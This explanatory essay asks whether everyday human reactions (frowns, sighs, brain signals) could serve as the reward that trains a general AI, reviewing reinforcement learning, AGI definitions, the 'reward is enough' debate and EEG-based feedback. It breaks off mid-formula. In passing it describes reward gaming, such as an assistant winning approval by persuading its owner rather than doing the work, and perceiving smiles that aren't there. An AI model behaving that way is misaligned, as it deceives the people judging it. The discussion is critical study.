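# Can human judgements, read from everyday behaviour, train an artificial general intelligence?

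## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score for what it does. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces the score, such as one that counts points in a game. Researchers have also taken the score from people who watch the program and say how well it is doing, and companies train today's AI assistants partly in this way. These people usually know they are judging, because they press a button or pick the better of two answers. But people also judge things all day without being asked. The question here is whether these everyday judgements could train a machine to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly the ability to handle as wide a range of tasks as a person does, about as well.

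Suppose a household assistant never shows its owner a rating form. She comes home, finds the shopping put away and says "oh, lovely". She opens the fridge, frowns at the tomatoes and moves them to the bowl on the counter. Later the assistant reads out a message while she is on the phone, and she irritably waves it off. She has judged it three times without intending to train it. If the assistant turns each reaction into a number and adjusts itself to earn higher ones, after a month it will presumably leave the tomatoes out of the fridge. The claim to be judged is that the same process, continued for years or across millions of households, would yield a machine that could also do her taxes, learn a card game from a guest and work out why the boiler keeps cutting out.

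### Learning from a reward

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formal picture. The learner is in some state and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number for that action. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of speaking up in a given situation. Training changes the policy so that it earns more reward.

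"More" needs some care, because actions have late effects. What training increases is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with each one shrunk by a discount factor γ (a number from 0 to 1) for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the assistant interrupts its owner's reading to ask whether she meant to leave a pan on the stove. She is immediately annoyed (−1), but three steps later, after seeing the pan, she is grateful (+2). With γ at 0.9, the interruption is worth −1 + 0.729 × 2, or about +0.46, and training makes it more likely. With the same reactions but γ at 0.5, it is worth −0.75, and training makes it less likely.

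Future rewards are unknown at the moment of acting, so many methods add a value function, which estimates the return to expect from each state under the current policy. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. Developers of language models often omit the value function. In group relative policy optimisation, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, the model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers whose reward is above the group's average. A household assistant can't make this comparison. If it puts the tomatoes in the fridge and the owner frowns, nobody can rerun the afternoon to see how she would have reacted to the alternative. The assistant also observes only part of the state, because her mood and what she meant by a request are hidden from it.

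In human reward, the number comes from a person's judgement. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020), the most common arrangement adds a person's reward F to the reward R that the environment already supplies, and the learner tries to maximise R + F. In some systems, including a bowling game and a simulated navigation task, the person's feedback is the only reward. This feedback need not agree with the score a designer would have chosen. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes agents that learned to keep exactly level with the other cars in the racing game Enduro, although the game awards points for overtaking. Human feedback can also be hard to interpret because, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note, it always arrives after the action and may concern one moment or a whole sequence. If the owner walks in and groans, the groan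 could be about the tomatoes or the music.

### Judging, telling and showing

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes evaluation, in which a person tells a machine how well it is doing, from instruction, in which the person tells it what to do. It counts demonstration as instruction, as when an expert steers a robot arm through a task for the robot to copy. These kinds of feedback carry different amounts of information. "That was bad" only counts against one action, while "tomatoes go in the bowl" names the right one, and a demonstration supplies a sequence of right ones. A machine that became capable by copying demonstrations would therefore be poor evidence that judgements can make a machine capable.

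Real corrections mix evaluation, demonstration and instruction. When the owner moves the tomatoes, her frown is an evaluation and the movement of her hand is a demonstration. If she also says "in the bowl, please", that is an instruction. Under the claim, only the evaluation counts as reward. The rest is just something the assistant sees or hears, and it has to learn from her later reactions that doing what she says tends to please her. A machine that starts with no language also has to learn what the words mean.

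### Judgements given on purpose, and judgements that leak out

An explicit judgement is an evaluation that a person gives in order to train an AI. An implicit judgement is one that an observer or a program infers from what the person does or undergoes anyway. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, separating preference labels and human-provided rewards from unobtrusive responses.

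A facial expression can be as explicit a judgement as a button press, because people can make one deliberately for the camera. Santaniello (2025), in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, complains that existing methods often require people to teach through unnatural expressions or gestures. The cleanest comparison of explicit and implicit judgements is in *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, which changed only the source of the judgement. Six people trained a simulated robot with the same learning method. Three judged its moves on a keyboard, and for the other three a program looked for signs in their brain activity that they had noticed an error.

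Some ordinary cases are harder to place:

- A sigh is normally implicit. But an owner who knows that the assistant listens for sighs may start sighing at it for effect, and then the same sound is explicit. A household where everybody understands how the assistant learns will probably drift that way.
- A rephrased question ("no, the pharmacy on Mill Road") is implicit, since she wants the closing time and has no thought of training anything. It contains an instruction too. And it may hold no judgement of the machine at all, if she has simply noticed that her own question was vague.
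- An abandoned task is implicit and very hard to read. She stops halfway through planning a holiday. Perhaps the plan was useless, perhaps it was already good enough, perhaps the doorbell rang. The same behaviour is compatible with a high score, a low one or none.
- A thumbs-up on a rating button is explicit. A thumbs-up across the kitchen, meaning "thanks, got it", is implicit, because she is answering the assistant and not grading it.

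Even a clear signal can mean opposite things from different evaluators. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with interaction grounded learning* (2023) gives the example of tail-wagging, which can show excitement over dinner in a dog and outrage in a cat. It also notes that recommendation services have long used clicks and viewing time to estimate enjoyment, because hardly anyone rates a film. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* suggests that facial expressions, gestures and gaze could also supplement or replace ratings. All these methods need a decoder, a model that estimates the judgement from the raw signal and can be wrong.

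### What would count as general

The promised result is an intelligence proportional to human general intelligence. "Proportional" could mean that the machine's abilities rise and fall with those of the people who judge it, but that is a hypothesis about training and needs its own evidence. It could also mean that the machine does about as many things as people do, about as well. The definition should use this second reading because it is simpler.

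*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage.

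Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also list ten abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, but with separate entries for learning, social cognition and knowledge of one's own thinking. They propose comparing the machine with a demographically representative sample of real adults rather than an imagined educated one. The adults would have at least an upper secondary education and do the same tasks as the machine under the same conditions. The result is a profile that shows where the machine falls in the human range on each ability. This is better than a single total because, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out, a system with a respectable average could still fail completely at reasoning or memory.

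Both frameworks measure what a system can do. The AI researcher François Chollet objects that enough training data can produce skill without intelligence, and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares Chollet's definition with that of Hendrycks and colleagues and an earlier one from Google DeepMind, and concludes that the three measure different quantities. The choice of definition mattered more in 2025, when the best entry in the competition on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles solved 24% of a set that people find easy. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version that places the player in unfamiliar environments. Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of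 the levels. On this test, at least, a machine learns new environments about as efficiently as people do.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ and nobody has settled which tasks count or what tools and resources to allow. That may be fatal to a mathematical theory, but a defined sample of adults and a published set of tasks are good enough for a practical question. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, would drop synthetic puzzles and test for reliable performance at real work, which the owner of a household assistant would also care about.

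General intelligence here will mean the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as people do. "People" are adults like those in the sample that Burnell and colleagues propose, and "about as well" means near or above the middle of that group, with no severe weakness in any essential ability. The system does not need a body. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the view that physical abilities widen a system's generality but are not required for it. An assistant that could run the house by voice but not carry a tray might therefore qualify. The definition also doesn't specify how the machine acquired its abilities, so it doesn't rule out training through human reward.

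### How developers train general systems now

Developers build the most general systems of late 2026 in stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of existing data, mostly made by people. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training data at more than ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) of text and over a billion images, including synthetic data from earlier models and, where users' settings allow, interactions with products such as ChatGPT. In the second stage, preference training, people or AI models standing in for them compare or grade answers, and the model shifts toward the kind they favour. Anthropic's June 2026 documentation for its model Claude Fable 5 says the company engages crowd workers to select preferences. Reward models, which learn from past judgements to predict how a person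 would judge something new, do much of the grading. In the open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), the stage called "reinforcement learning from human feedback" uses such a model and no fresh human labels. The next stage uses checkable rewards, which an automatic test computes by, for example, comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program's test suite. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, while checkable rewards teach judgement against a program. The details vary between developers. The team behind the open model *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained separate experts by reinforcement learning in five domains, including search and scientific reasoning, merged them, and then went back to training on examples to close the remaining gaps.

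### Three versions of the claim

The strong claim is that human reward suffices without pretraining. The learner may observe its surroundings, but its only reward is human judgement (R + F without the R). It gets no library of text, game score or test suite, so it has to learn everything, including English, while earning approval. If it also trains itself to predict what it will see next, some of its knowledge comes from observation, and anyone crediting human reward with a success would have to subtract that part. The bowling game and the navigation task show that a person can be the sole source of reward on a small problem. The strong claim requires a learner that starts from nothing and goes on to handle unfamiliar tasks that nobody ever judged it on. The claim would be weaker if a lifetime of human reactions turned out to carry too little information, or if such learners kept stalling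 until somebody gave them other data. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a study of agents that follow people's requests, also warns of a practical problem, which is that people will have little incentive to engage with agents that are not reasonably capable from the start.

The middle claim allows pretraining, which removes that worry. A pretrained assistant can already talk and has learned much of what people have written down. Human reward then has to produce whatever else AGI requires, without checkable rewards. A fair test would train two copies of one pretrained model, one with human reward only and the other with checkable rewards too. The result would strongly support the claim if the first copy kept pace across the whole range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. It would count against the claim if that copy fell behind on anything essential, or if human reward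 only brought out abilities that pretraining had already supplied while AGI required new ones. Reward from a model fitted to people's judgements still counts as human reward, though indirectly. Preferences supplied by an AI model are harder to classify, and the less they depend on human judgements, the less they support the claim.

The weak claim is that human reward is one useful signal among several. This claim is about capability, so the fact that developers already collect preferences doesn't settle it. Judgements might make a model more agreeable without enabling it to do anything new. The claim would be false if a model trained without human judgements could handle at least as wide a range of tasks. It is most likely to hold for tasks that can't be checked automatically. Yang and colleagues mention creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent interactions, where several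 outcomes may be valid and their quality depends on context and preference.

Any of these claims can concern explicit or implicit judgements, and evidence about one kind does not automatically apply to the other. If a model improves when trained on paid raters' comparisons, that is evidence about human reward in general, but much weaker evidence about the frowns and sighs of someone who is thinking about something else. The everyday version of each claim also requires evidence that ordinary behaviour yields enough judgements, and that a decoder can read them well enough for a model to learn from them.

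## The argument that human reward could be enough

Anyone who wants to make the case for human reward has to piece it together from works with other purposes. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A learner that maximises reward in a rich enough environment will develop general abilities.
2. Human judgements can serve as that reward.
3. People judge almost every kind of task, so the signal is broad.
4. People themselves become intelligent partly through other people's reactions to them.

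If the first two premises were true without qualification, the conclusion would follow. Human judgement is broad, which is a reason to prefer it to other rewards, and human childhood would be an example of the method having worked before.

### Premise 1: maximising reward produces general abilities

In *Reward is enough*, the best-known defence of this premise, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that every ability that belongs to intelligence can be explained as a means of earning as much reward as possible. A squirrel whose only reward is a full stomach still has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose hiding places, remember those places and mislead other squirrels about them. A good memory isn't rewarded directly, but the squirrel would go hungry without it. On this view, almost any reward will do, because the range of abilities an agent needs comes from the world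 it acts in. Even a machine that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might end up studying tides, persuading people to help and founding a company.

The hypothesis leaves open how to build such a machine, so Silver and colleagues add a conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in a complex environment will in practice develop general intelligence. Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It mastered openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems, and the same method then worked for chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues admit that such examples are far narrower than the natural world, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. Richard Sutton, one of the four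 authors, said more bluntly in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), that "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

The case for human reward depends on the conjecture holding within a feasible amount of experience, and on what the learner may use besides reward. Silver and colleagues respond to the worry that reward provides too little information by saying that an agent can also learn to predict what it will observe and can watch other agents. They list teachers, tools and libraries among the things that shape a human mind. A machine that read a library's books to earn reward from its owner would fit their conjecture, but it would be poor evidence for the strong claim, which doesn't allow the learner to use a library.

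Critics also objected to the logic. The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the hypothesis circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He compares this to the character in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Samim Winiger (2021), an AI researcher in Berlin, called the view a "somewhat fringe philosophical position, misleadingly presented as hard science". Sutton gives the critics some support when he says, in AIhub's interview, that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If so, the hypothesis is untestable, because any system that was generally good at maximising reward would count as intelligent.

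The charge is fair against the hypothesis, which is more a way of describing intelligence than a prediction about it. It is weaker against the conjecture, which can fail on the definition of general intelligence used here, because a learner's reward could rise for years while it remained hopeless at unfamiliar problems. Defenders could blame such a failure on the agent or the environment, since they never specify how powerful the agent or how complex the environment must be. Human reward makes this defence slightly harder, because the environment is ordinary life and the reward is people's reactions.

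*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also gives reward only partial support. It ranks "the ability to maximize rewards" among the simplest definitions of intelligence and considers it fruitful for research, but finds that this definition cannot account for various other concepts of intelligence. It would keep the emphasis on interaction with an environment. McGill University's lecture slides on *Reward is Enough* propose "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title. If intelligence comes mainly from interaction, an owner's frowns may matter less to a household assistant's learning than its interaction with the household.

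Roitblat's other objection is that reward can only select among actions that a learner already produces. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly like a bat. He argues in TechTalks that AlphaZero's designers gave it a great deal of help by supplying the rules, the representation of the board and a search procedure, and that it had no way of stacking the stones or throwing the board on the floor. A general intelligence would have to formulate problems for itself. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, replies that people have often made such arguments about neural networks and that the networks have always ended up performing the tasks, but he doesn't explain how.

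A better reply is that small actions combine. An assistant that can output any letter can output any sentence, including a correct tax return, so in a sense every action is already available to it. The difficulty is finding the right output, because reward cannot favour an answer that the learner has never produced, and a learner that starts with random letters would take impractically long to produce its first useful paragraph. Pretraining removes most of this difficulty, so Roitblat's objection weakens the strong claim much more than the middle one.

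### Is a single number enough?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that the pursuit of reward can drive intelligence but object to reducing the reward to one number. They would give the learner a list of numbers, one for each objective. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises.

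Suppose the assistant can clean in three ways, each scored for thoroughness and quiet. Method A scores 10 and 0, method B scores 0 and 10, and method C scores 4 and 4. The owner works from home and prefers C, but C doesn't come first under any weighting of the two scores. With a weight of w on thoroughness and 1 − w on quiet, A is worth 10w and B is worth 10(1 − w), so one of them is always worth at least 5, while C is always worth 4.

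When the reward comes from a person, however, nobody has to choose weights. The owner sees the floor, hears the vacuum cleaner and reacts to the combination. She can smile at C and scowl at A and B, and each reaction still gives a single number as the reward. The example is therefore a stronger objection to a designer's formula than to human reward.

There are preferences that no reward of the usual kind can express, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which. They proved that a person's preferences fit a reward if and only if they meet five conditions:

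- Completeness: she can compare any two outcomes, even if only to say that she is indifferent.
- Transitivity: her preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when each is mixed, with the same probability, with a third option C.
- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and changes nothing else.

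When all five hold, some reward r and discount γ satisfy

value(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × value(h)

where t is an event and h is whatever follows it. This is the return that reinforcement learning already maximises, except that the discount may differ from one event to the next.

Ordinary owners could break these conditions. An owner who would not accept even the smallest chance of waking the baby, however much cleaning got done, violates continuity, though most parents accept some chance when they run the dishwasher. A budget that applies on average violates independence. Suppose an owner rejects meal plan B, which overspends by £10 a week, for the duller plan A, which exactly meets the budget. Now suppose a coin toss decides each week between her chosen plan and a very cheap plan C, which underspends by £10. Mixing B with C meets the budget on average and tastes better than mixing A with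 C, so she switches to B. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward can encode a goal only if the goal makes every pair of options comparable. In AIhub's interview, which came out before the paper by Vamplew and colleagues, Sutton argued that people trade off seemingly incomparable goods all the time, because the world makes them. He intends to keep the single number as his null hypothesis for as long as he can.

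A human evaluator has one advantage over a formula because a person can remember earlier events. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) repeats the concern that a reward may be unable to express some complex goals. An owner may not care whether the spare keys are kept in the drawer or on the hook, as long as they are always in the same place. A reward that depends only on the latest event cannot express this preference, but the owner remembers where the keys were yesterday. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the observations of an outside designer, who may see more than the agent does.

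The owner is worse placed in another respect. Bowling and colleagues set aside the evidence of human irrationality, arguing that having a goal is different from pursuing it sensibly. That defence does not work for implicit judgements, because a decoder infers the reward from the behaviour itself. If the owner frowns at the tomatoes on Monday but not on Tuesday, because she slept better, the reward will be inconsistent too.

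Vamplew and colleagues also worry that an assistant trained on a single reward would adapt slowly when its owner's priorities change. If she has a baby, for example, quiet matters more than thoroughness. An assistant that had tracked the two separately could adjust at once, but one that had seen only her overall approval would have to learn again. They concede that a learner might develop its own internal signals, much as evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced animals with hunger, thirst and pain. But they think it more practical to build the separate signals in. They also agree that one number is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and the beginnings of language. Their objection to using one number for AGI is largely about danger, so they dispute what it could achieve less than their title suggests. In the journal version, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) call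 such a reward insufficient for "human-aligned" AGI.

*Reward is not enough*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives a more awkward example. A young bird has to learn its song and also decide how long to practise. The part of its brain that controls singing should get more reward when the song is better, while the part that decides whether to practise should get more reward for practising when the song is worse. A single signal couldn't train both parts properly, and birds' brains use two. Byrnes then imagines a man whose entire brain learns from a single signal. The man wakes on a camping trip to see a huge spider running at him, and the learning rule adjusts every part of his brain to make that experience rarer, presumably including the part that recognises spiders.

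An assistant that learned everything from its owner's mood would have the same problem, since it is easier to see smiles that aren't there than to earn real ones. Part of it has to learn what is true by prediction, whether or not the answer is welcome. Human reward could still be its only reward, but it would also learn from prediction. More than five years after *Reward is not enough*, a reader commented on it that current AI systems look like this, with an enormous predictive core and comparatively little reinforcement learning on top.

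### Premise 2: human judgements can be that reward

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated that sixty people might program an adult mind by hand in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. Events shortly before a punishment signal would become less likely to recur, and events shortly before a reward signal more likely. This is recognisably reinforcement learning with a teacher as the source of reward. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. He also wanted to use human judgement to improve the machine's design. The experimenter would compare child machines, keep the better learners and change the design, a process like natural selection but faster.

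Turing accepted the weak claim but rejected the strong one. He wrote that rewards and punishments "can at best be a part of the teaching process", because they carry so little information. The teacher also needs "unemotional" channels for giving the machine orders in some language. Rewards and punishments can teach the machine to obey these orders, which then make many further rewards and punishments unnecessary.

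*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) plans such an education in detail. Its Learner starts as a blank slate in a simulated world made of text. A scripted program called the Teacher sets tasks and gives rewards, and human users later take over. Rewards are only +1 or −1 so that users needn't think about amounts. The Learner first earns reward by repeating characters and words. Next it earns reward by sending commands such as "I move" to its environment, and later only if the commands work, so walking into a wall earns nothing. Eventually the Teacher just asks for an apple and leaves the Learner to find one.

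But the Teacher also instructs. After the Learner has moved twice, the Teacher tells it that this is called "move two times". When the Learner asks how to find an apple, the Teacher tells it to turn right, move twice and pick the apple. Mikolov and colleagues expect the Learner to go on to read the internet, and they suggest that explicit reward could stop in its "adulthood". They also allow the environment to give rewards for events such as eating or getting hurt. So the roadmap does not rely on human reward alone, and it is a plan rather than a report of a machine that learned this way. It puts users in charge of the reward so that the machine will be useful to them, which is a good reason to want human reward but not evidence that human reward makes a machine intelligent.

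Silver and colleagues accept human judgement as a possible reward. People could supply it through deliberate reinforcement, clicks, a thumbs-up, questionnaires or speech, which would help with goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. They mention a kitchen robot whose cleanliness score comes from occasional human inspection. Later, however, they list objectives "specified by a human-in-the-loop" among special cases and warn that solutions to specialised problems do not usually generalise. They never call human judgement an especially good reward.

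The argument that almost any reward will do gives no reason to choose human judgement over, say, collecting pebbles. Pebbles even have an advantage, because a machine can't collect one by persuading someone that it has, whereas it could win a favourable judgement that way. In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton themselves prefer rewards that measure the consequences of actions to rewards based on people's judgements of those actions.

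The mechanism behind premise 1 also limits what human reward can teach. An agent acquires the abilities that its environment repeatedly requires for higher reward, so human reward trains competence only where people notice its absence. For example, an assistant may get the same thanks for an accurate tax return as for a merely plausible one. The owner may learn of an error months later, when the tax office writes, but their displeasure only helps the assistant if it can connect that reaction with the right line of the form.

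Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, come closest to the everyday version of the claim. They argue that labelled examples and game scores are too limited to produce a generally intelligent AI, and that other researchers had therefore tried giving machines inherent drives, such as curiosity or a drive to be able to affect their surroundings, but had overlooked "the drive for positive social interactions". A machine with that drive would read people's faces, body language and tone, and favour whatever seemed to please them. A home assistant could notice an angry tone and stop doing what provoked it, without anyone deliberately training it. Jaques and colleagues expect such a machine to learn which features of a task matter to people, and they say that social awareness "may be a key component of AGI". Since they propose the social drive as an addition to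 the others, they are making the weak claim, applied to implicit judgements.

### Premise 3: people judge almost every kind of task

None of these works argues for this premise at length. Jaques and colleagues say that non-verbal reactions are available everywhere at no extra effort, and that for some tasks, such as making pictures people like, human reaction is the only standard. The same point applies to writing a tactful letter of condolence. Most adults can react to such a letter, but nobody has written a test for its tact comparable to a game's score or a program's test suite.

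This breadth is useful if premise 1 is only partly true, because people could then reward tact, good planning and clear explanation directly instead of hoping that the pursuit of something else would require them. If premise 1 were true in its strongest form, the breadth would be unnecessary, since a narrow reward for collecting pebbles would produce every ability anyway. Silver and colleagues consider rewarding abilities directly uninteresting, because a designer can always choose a reward that induces a particular behaviour, but it may be the more dependable approach for someone trying to build the machine.

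People react to far more than they can assess, which weakens the premise. An owner will react to a diagnosis of the boiler, a proof or a pension plan, but her reaction will often depend on whether it sounds right. She also reacts mainly to results, so she can reward good planning or memory only through their effects.

One household also doesn't cover a wide range of tasks. Millions of households would, but their judgements would conflict because, as Vamplew and colleagues stress, people differ in their values and change their priorities over time. A joke that amuses one household can offend another. A learner that knows who is judging may still be able to handle this, because it can treat the differences as facts about people. A learner that sees only the pooled reactions might well end up telling only jokes that nobody minds.

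### Premise 4: people become intelligent through others' reactions

Turing's proposal relies on the analogy with a child. Jaques and colleagues cite evidence that recognising emotions influences children's cognitive development, as well as social learning theory, which holds that people learn largely by observing the attitudes and behaviour of others. Most of this research concerns how children learn by watching and understanding other people, rather than by being judged by them. Mikolov and colleagues do not use the analogy. They claim "no psychological plausibility" for their methods, since children have senses and inborn abilities that their Learner lacks.

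Language is the best test of the premise, because nearly every child acquires it and a general intelligence could hardly do without it. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech by reinforcement. In TechTalks, Roitblat retells the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1959 reply. When someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that some feature of the painting once accompanied a reward for saying so. But the person might equally have said "crooked" or "let's get some lunch", and Skinner could have explained either remark the same way. Chomsky argues that an explanation which fits every possible remark explains none of them, though this does not show that rewards play no part in learning to speak. In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Glukhov thinks the reward-is-enough hypothesis overlaps substantially with radical behaviourism. Silver and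 colleagues see a difference because their agents can build and use internal states.

In *Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech* (1970), the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon compared parents' responses to children's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Approval depended on whether the child had said something true. When a girl said of her mother "he a girl", a parent agreed, but a well-formed sentence that gave the wrong day for a television programme got a no. Brown and Hanlon also checked for a less direct reward, being understood, and found no evidence that it favoured the more mature constructions. The children's grammar still improved. Stephen Hanson, the psychologist who interviews Sutton for AIhub, tells a familiar anecdote in which a mother corrects "we go to the store" to "we went", but the child insists on "go".

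Later work found a signal that Brown and Hanlon's categories had missed. When a child says "she falled", an adult may answer "she fell? Oh dear." Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark, in *Adult Reformulations of Child Errors as Negative Evidence* (2003), found that adults reformulated children's sentences in this way more often after errors than after correct sentences, and that children often took up the correction. The reformulation looks like an implicit judgement, given by someone who is thinking about the fall, not the grammar. But it also contains the right answer, which makes it partly a demonstration. A child would learn much more slowly from the judgement alone. Gary Marcus had calculated in *Negative Evidence in Language Acquisition* (1993) that a child relying on how often parents respond in a certain way would have to repeat the same sentence at least 85 times to be reasonably sure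 that it was ungrammatical.

Silver and colleagues argue that language is rewarded for what it achieves. An agent that understands "danger" avoids harm, and one that can negotiate for food gets to eat. This plausibly explains why a toddler learns to ask for juice. It is less convincing about grammar, given Brown and Hanlon's finding, because a child who says "she falled" gets the same sympathy as one who says "she fell".

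Children also learn by watching. In *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses* (1965), the psychologist Albert Bandura showed children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished copied the attack less than the others did. When Bandura then offered all of them treats for copying what they had seen, the difference disappeared. They had learned the actions without any reward of their own, and the prospect of reward affected whether they performed them. Silver and colleagues speculate that reward could drive this kind of learning too, as when a baby comes to choose the foods its mother chooses. If they are right, reward explains why the baby watches its mother, but the baby still learns from her which foods to choose.

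Other people's reactions seem to help children learn, mostly when they come with words or examples. This supports the weak claim but gives little support to the strong one, especially since a baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution and the learner in the strong claim does not.

### The premises still to be tested

A machine does not have to learn the way children do, so the argument can hold without premise 4. Premise 1 is too vague to test in general, but researchers can test it for this reward by checking whether a learner that gets better at winning approval also gets better at the tasks.

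Premise 2 depends on measurements, and Jaques and colleagues supply a first one. They found that viewers' facial expressions carried information about how much they liked a program's sketches, and they used those expressions to make the program draw sketches that people preferred. For the premise to hold, a decoder must recover judgements of all sorts of work, not only sketches, from faces, voices or brain activity with tolerable accuracy, and those judgements must indicate what the learner should change. Premise 3 requires evidence about which tasks people judge in everyday use, and whether they can still tell good work from bad when the machine has more knowledge than they do. The argument also needs an unlisted premise, that ordinary life yields enough judgements for a learner to become general in a feasible time.

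## Reading judgements from faces and brain activity

An involuntary reaction becomes a reward through a series of steps: stimulus, signal, decoder, estimated judgement, policy update. For example, the stimulus might be an assistant putting tomatoes in the fridge. Its owner reacts, and a camera or sensor records a signal. The decoder turns this signal into an estimated judgement, perhaps a 70% probability that she has noticed a mistake. If the reward is one minus that probability, putting the tomatoes in the fridge gets a reward of 0.3. Putting them in a bowl on the counter, which she hardly reacts to, might get 0.9, so the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards using the bowl.

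To train the decoder, researchers record people's reactions to events whose quality is already known, either because the people rated the events or because the task has a score. The decoder learns to predict that quality from the reactions, and can then estimate the quality of events that nobody has labelled.

### Two ways to record a brain's reaction

When people notice an error, their own or somebody else's, the electrical activity of their brains changes in a characteristic way called an error-related potential. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes it as a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The response is automatic. Electroencephalography (EEG) detects it through electrodes on the scalp, which can time brain activity to the millisecond but locate it only roughly.

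The peaks look clear in a graph because it averages many trials (185 in Poole and Lee's example). A learner needs a judgement on one action, but in a single trial, other brain activity and noise obscure the peaks. A decoder therefore has to filter the recording and pick out the informative features before classifying it.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead and measures changes in blood flow in the front of the brain. According to *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, it locates activity more precisely than EEG and is less affected by the person's movement. But blood flow takes five to seven seconds to respond. An agent that acts every 1.5 seconds will have made three or four more moves by then, so the decoder must identify which move the person objected to.

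### EEG as a reward for game players and a robot arm

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded EEG from five people who silently watched a program play three simple games. In Wobble it moved a cursor left or right to a nearby target, in Catch it moved a cart under a falling egg, and in Maze it looked for a route to a fixed goal. They used a decoder to tell wrong moves from right ones in the recordings. They scored it by the probability that it rated a randomly chosen wrong move as more error-like than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The decoder scored 0.77 on Wobble, 0.83 on Catch and 0.89 on Maze.

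These decoders were trained on labelled errors from the same game, but researchers who can already label every wrong move in a task hardly need a person's brain activity to find them. So Xu and colleagues also trained a decoder on Catch, where the right move is obvious, and used it unchanged on Maze. It scored 0.81, while a decoder trained on Wobble scored only 0.69. The Catch result is encouraging for human reward because a general learner would constantly face tasks for which nobody had labelled any errors.

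The simplest way to use the decoder was to subtract a penalty whenever it detected an error. This sped up learning, but somebody had to watch every training step, about 2,000 moves per person on Maze. In a more economical version, each person watched up to 20 games before training began. Xu and colleagues fitted a reward function to the decoded reactions, and the agent then trained without an audience on

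reward = r_e + 3e^(−n/80) × r_a

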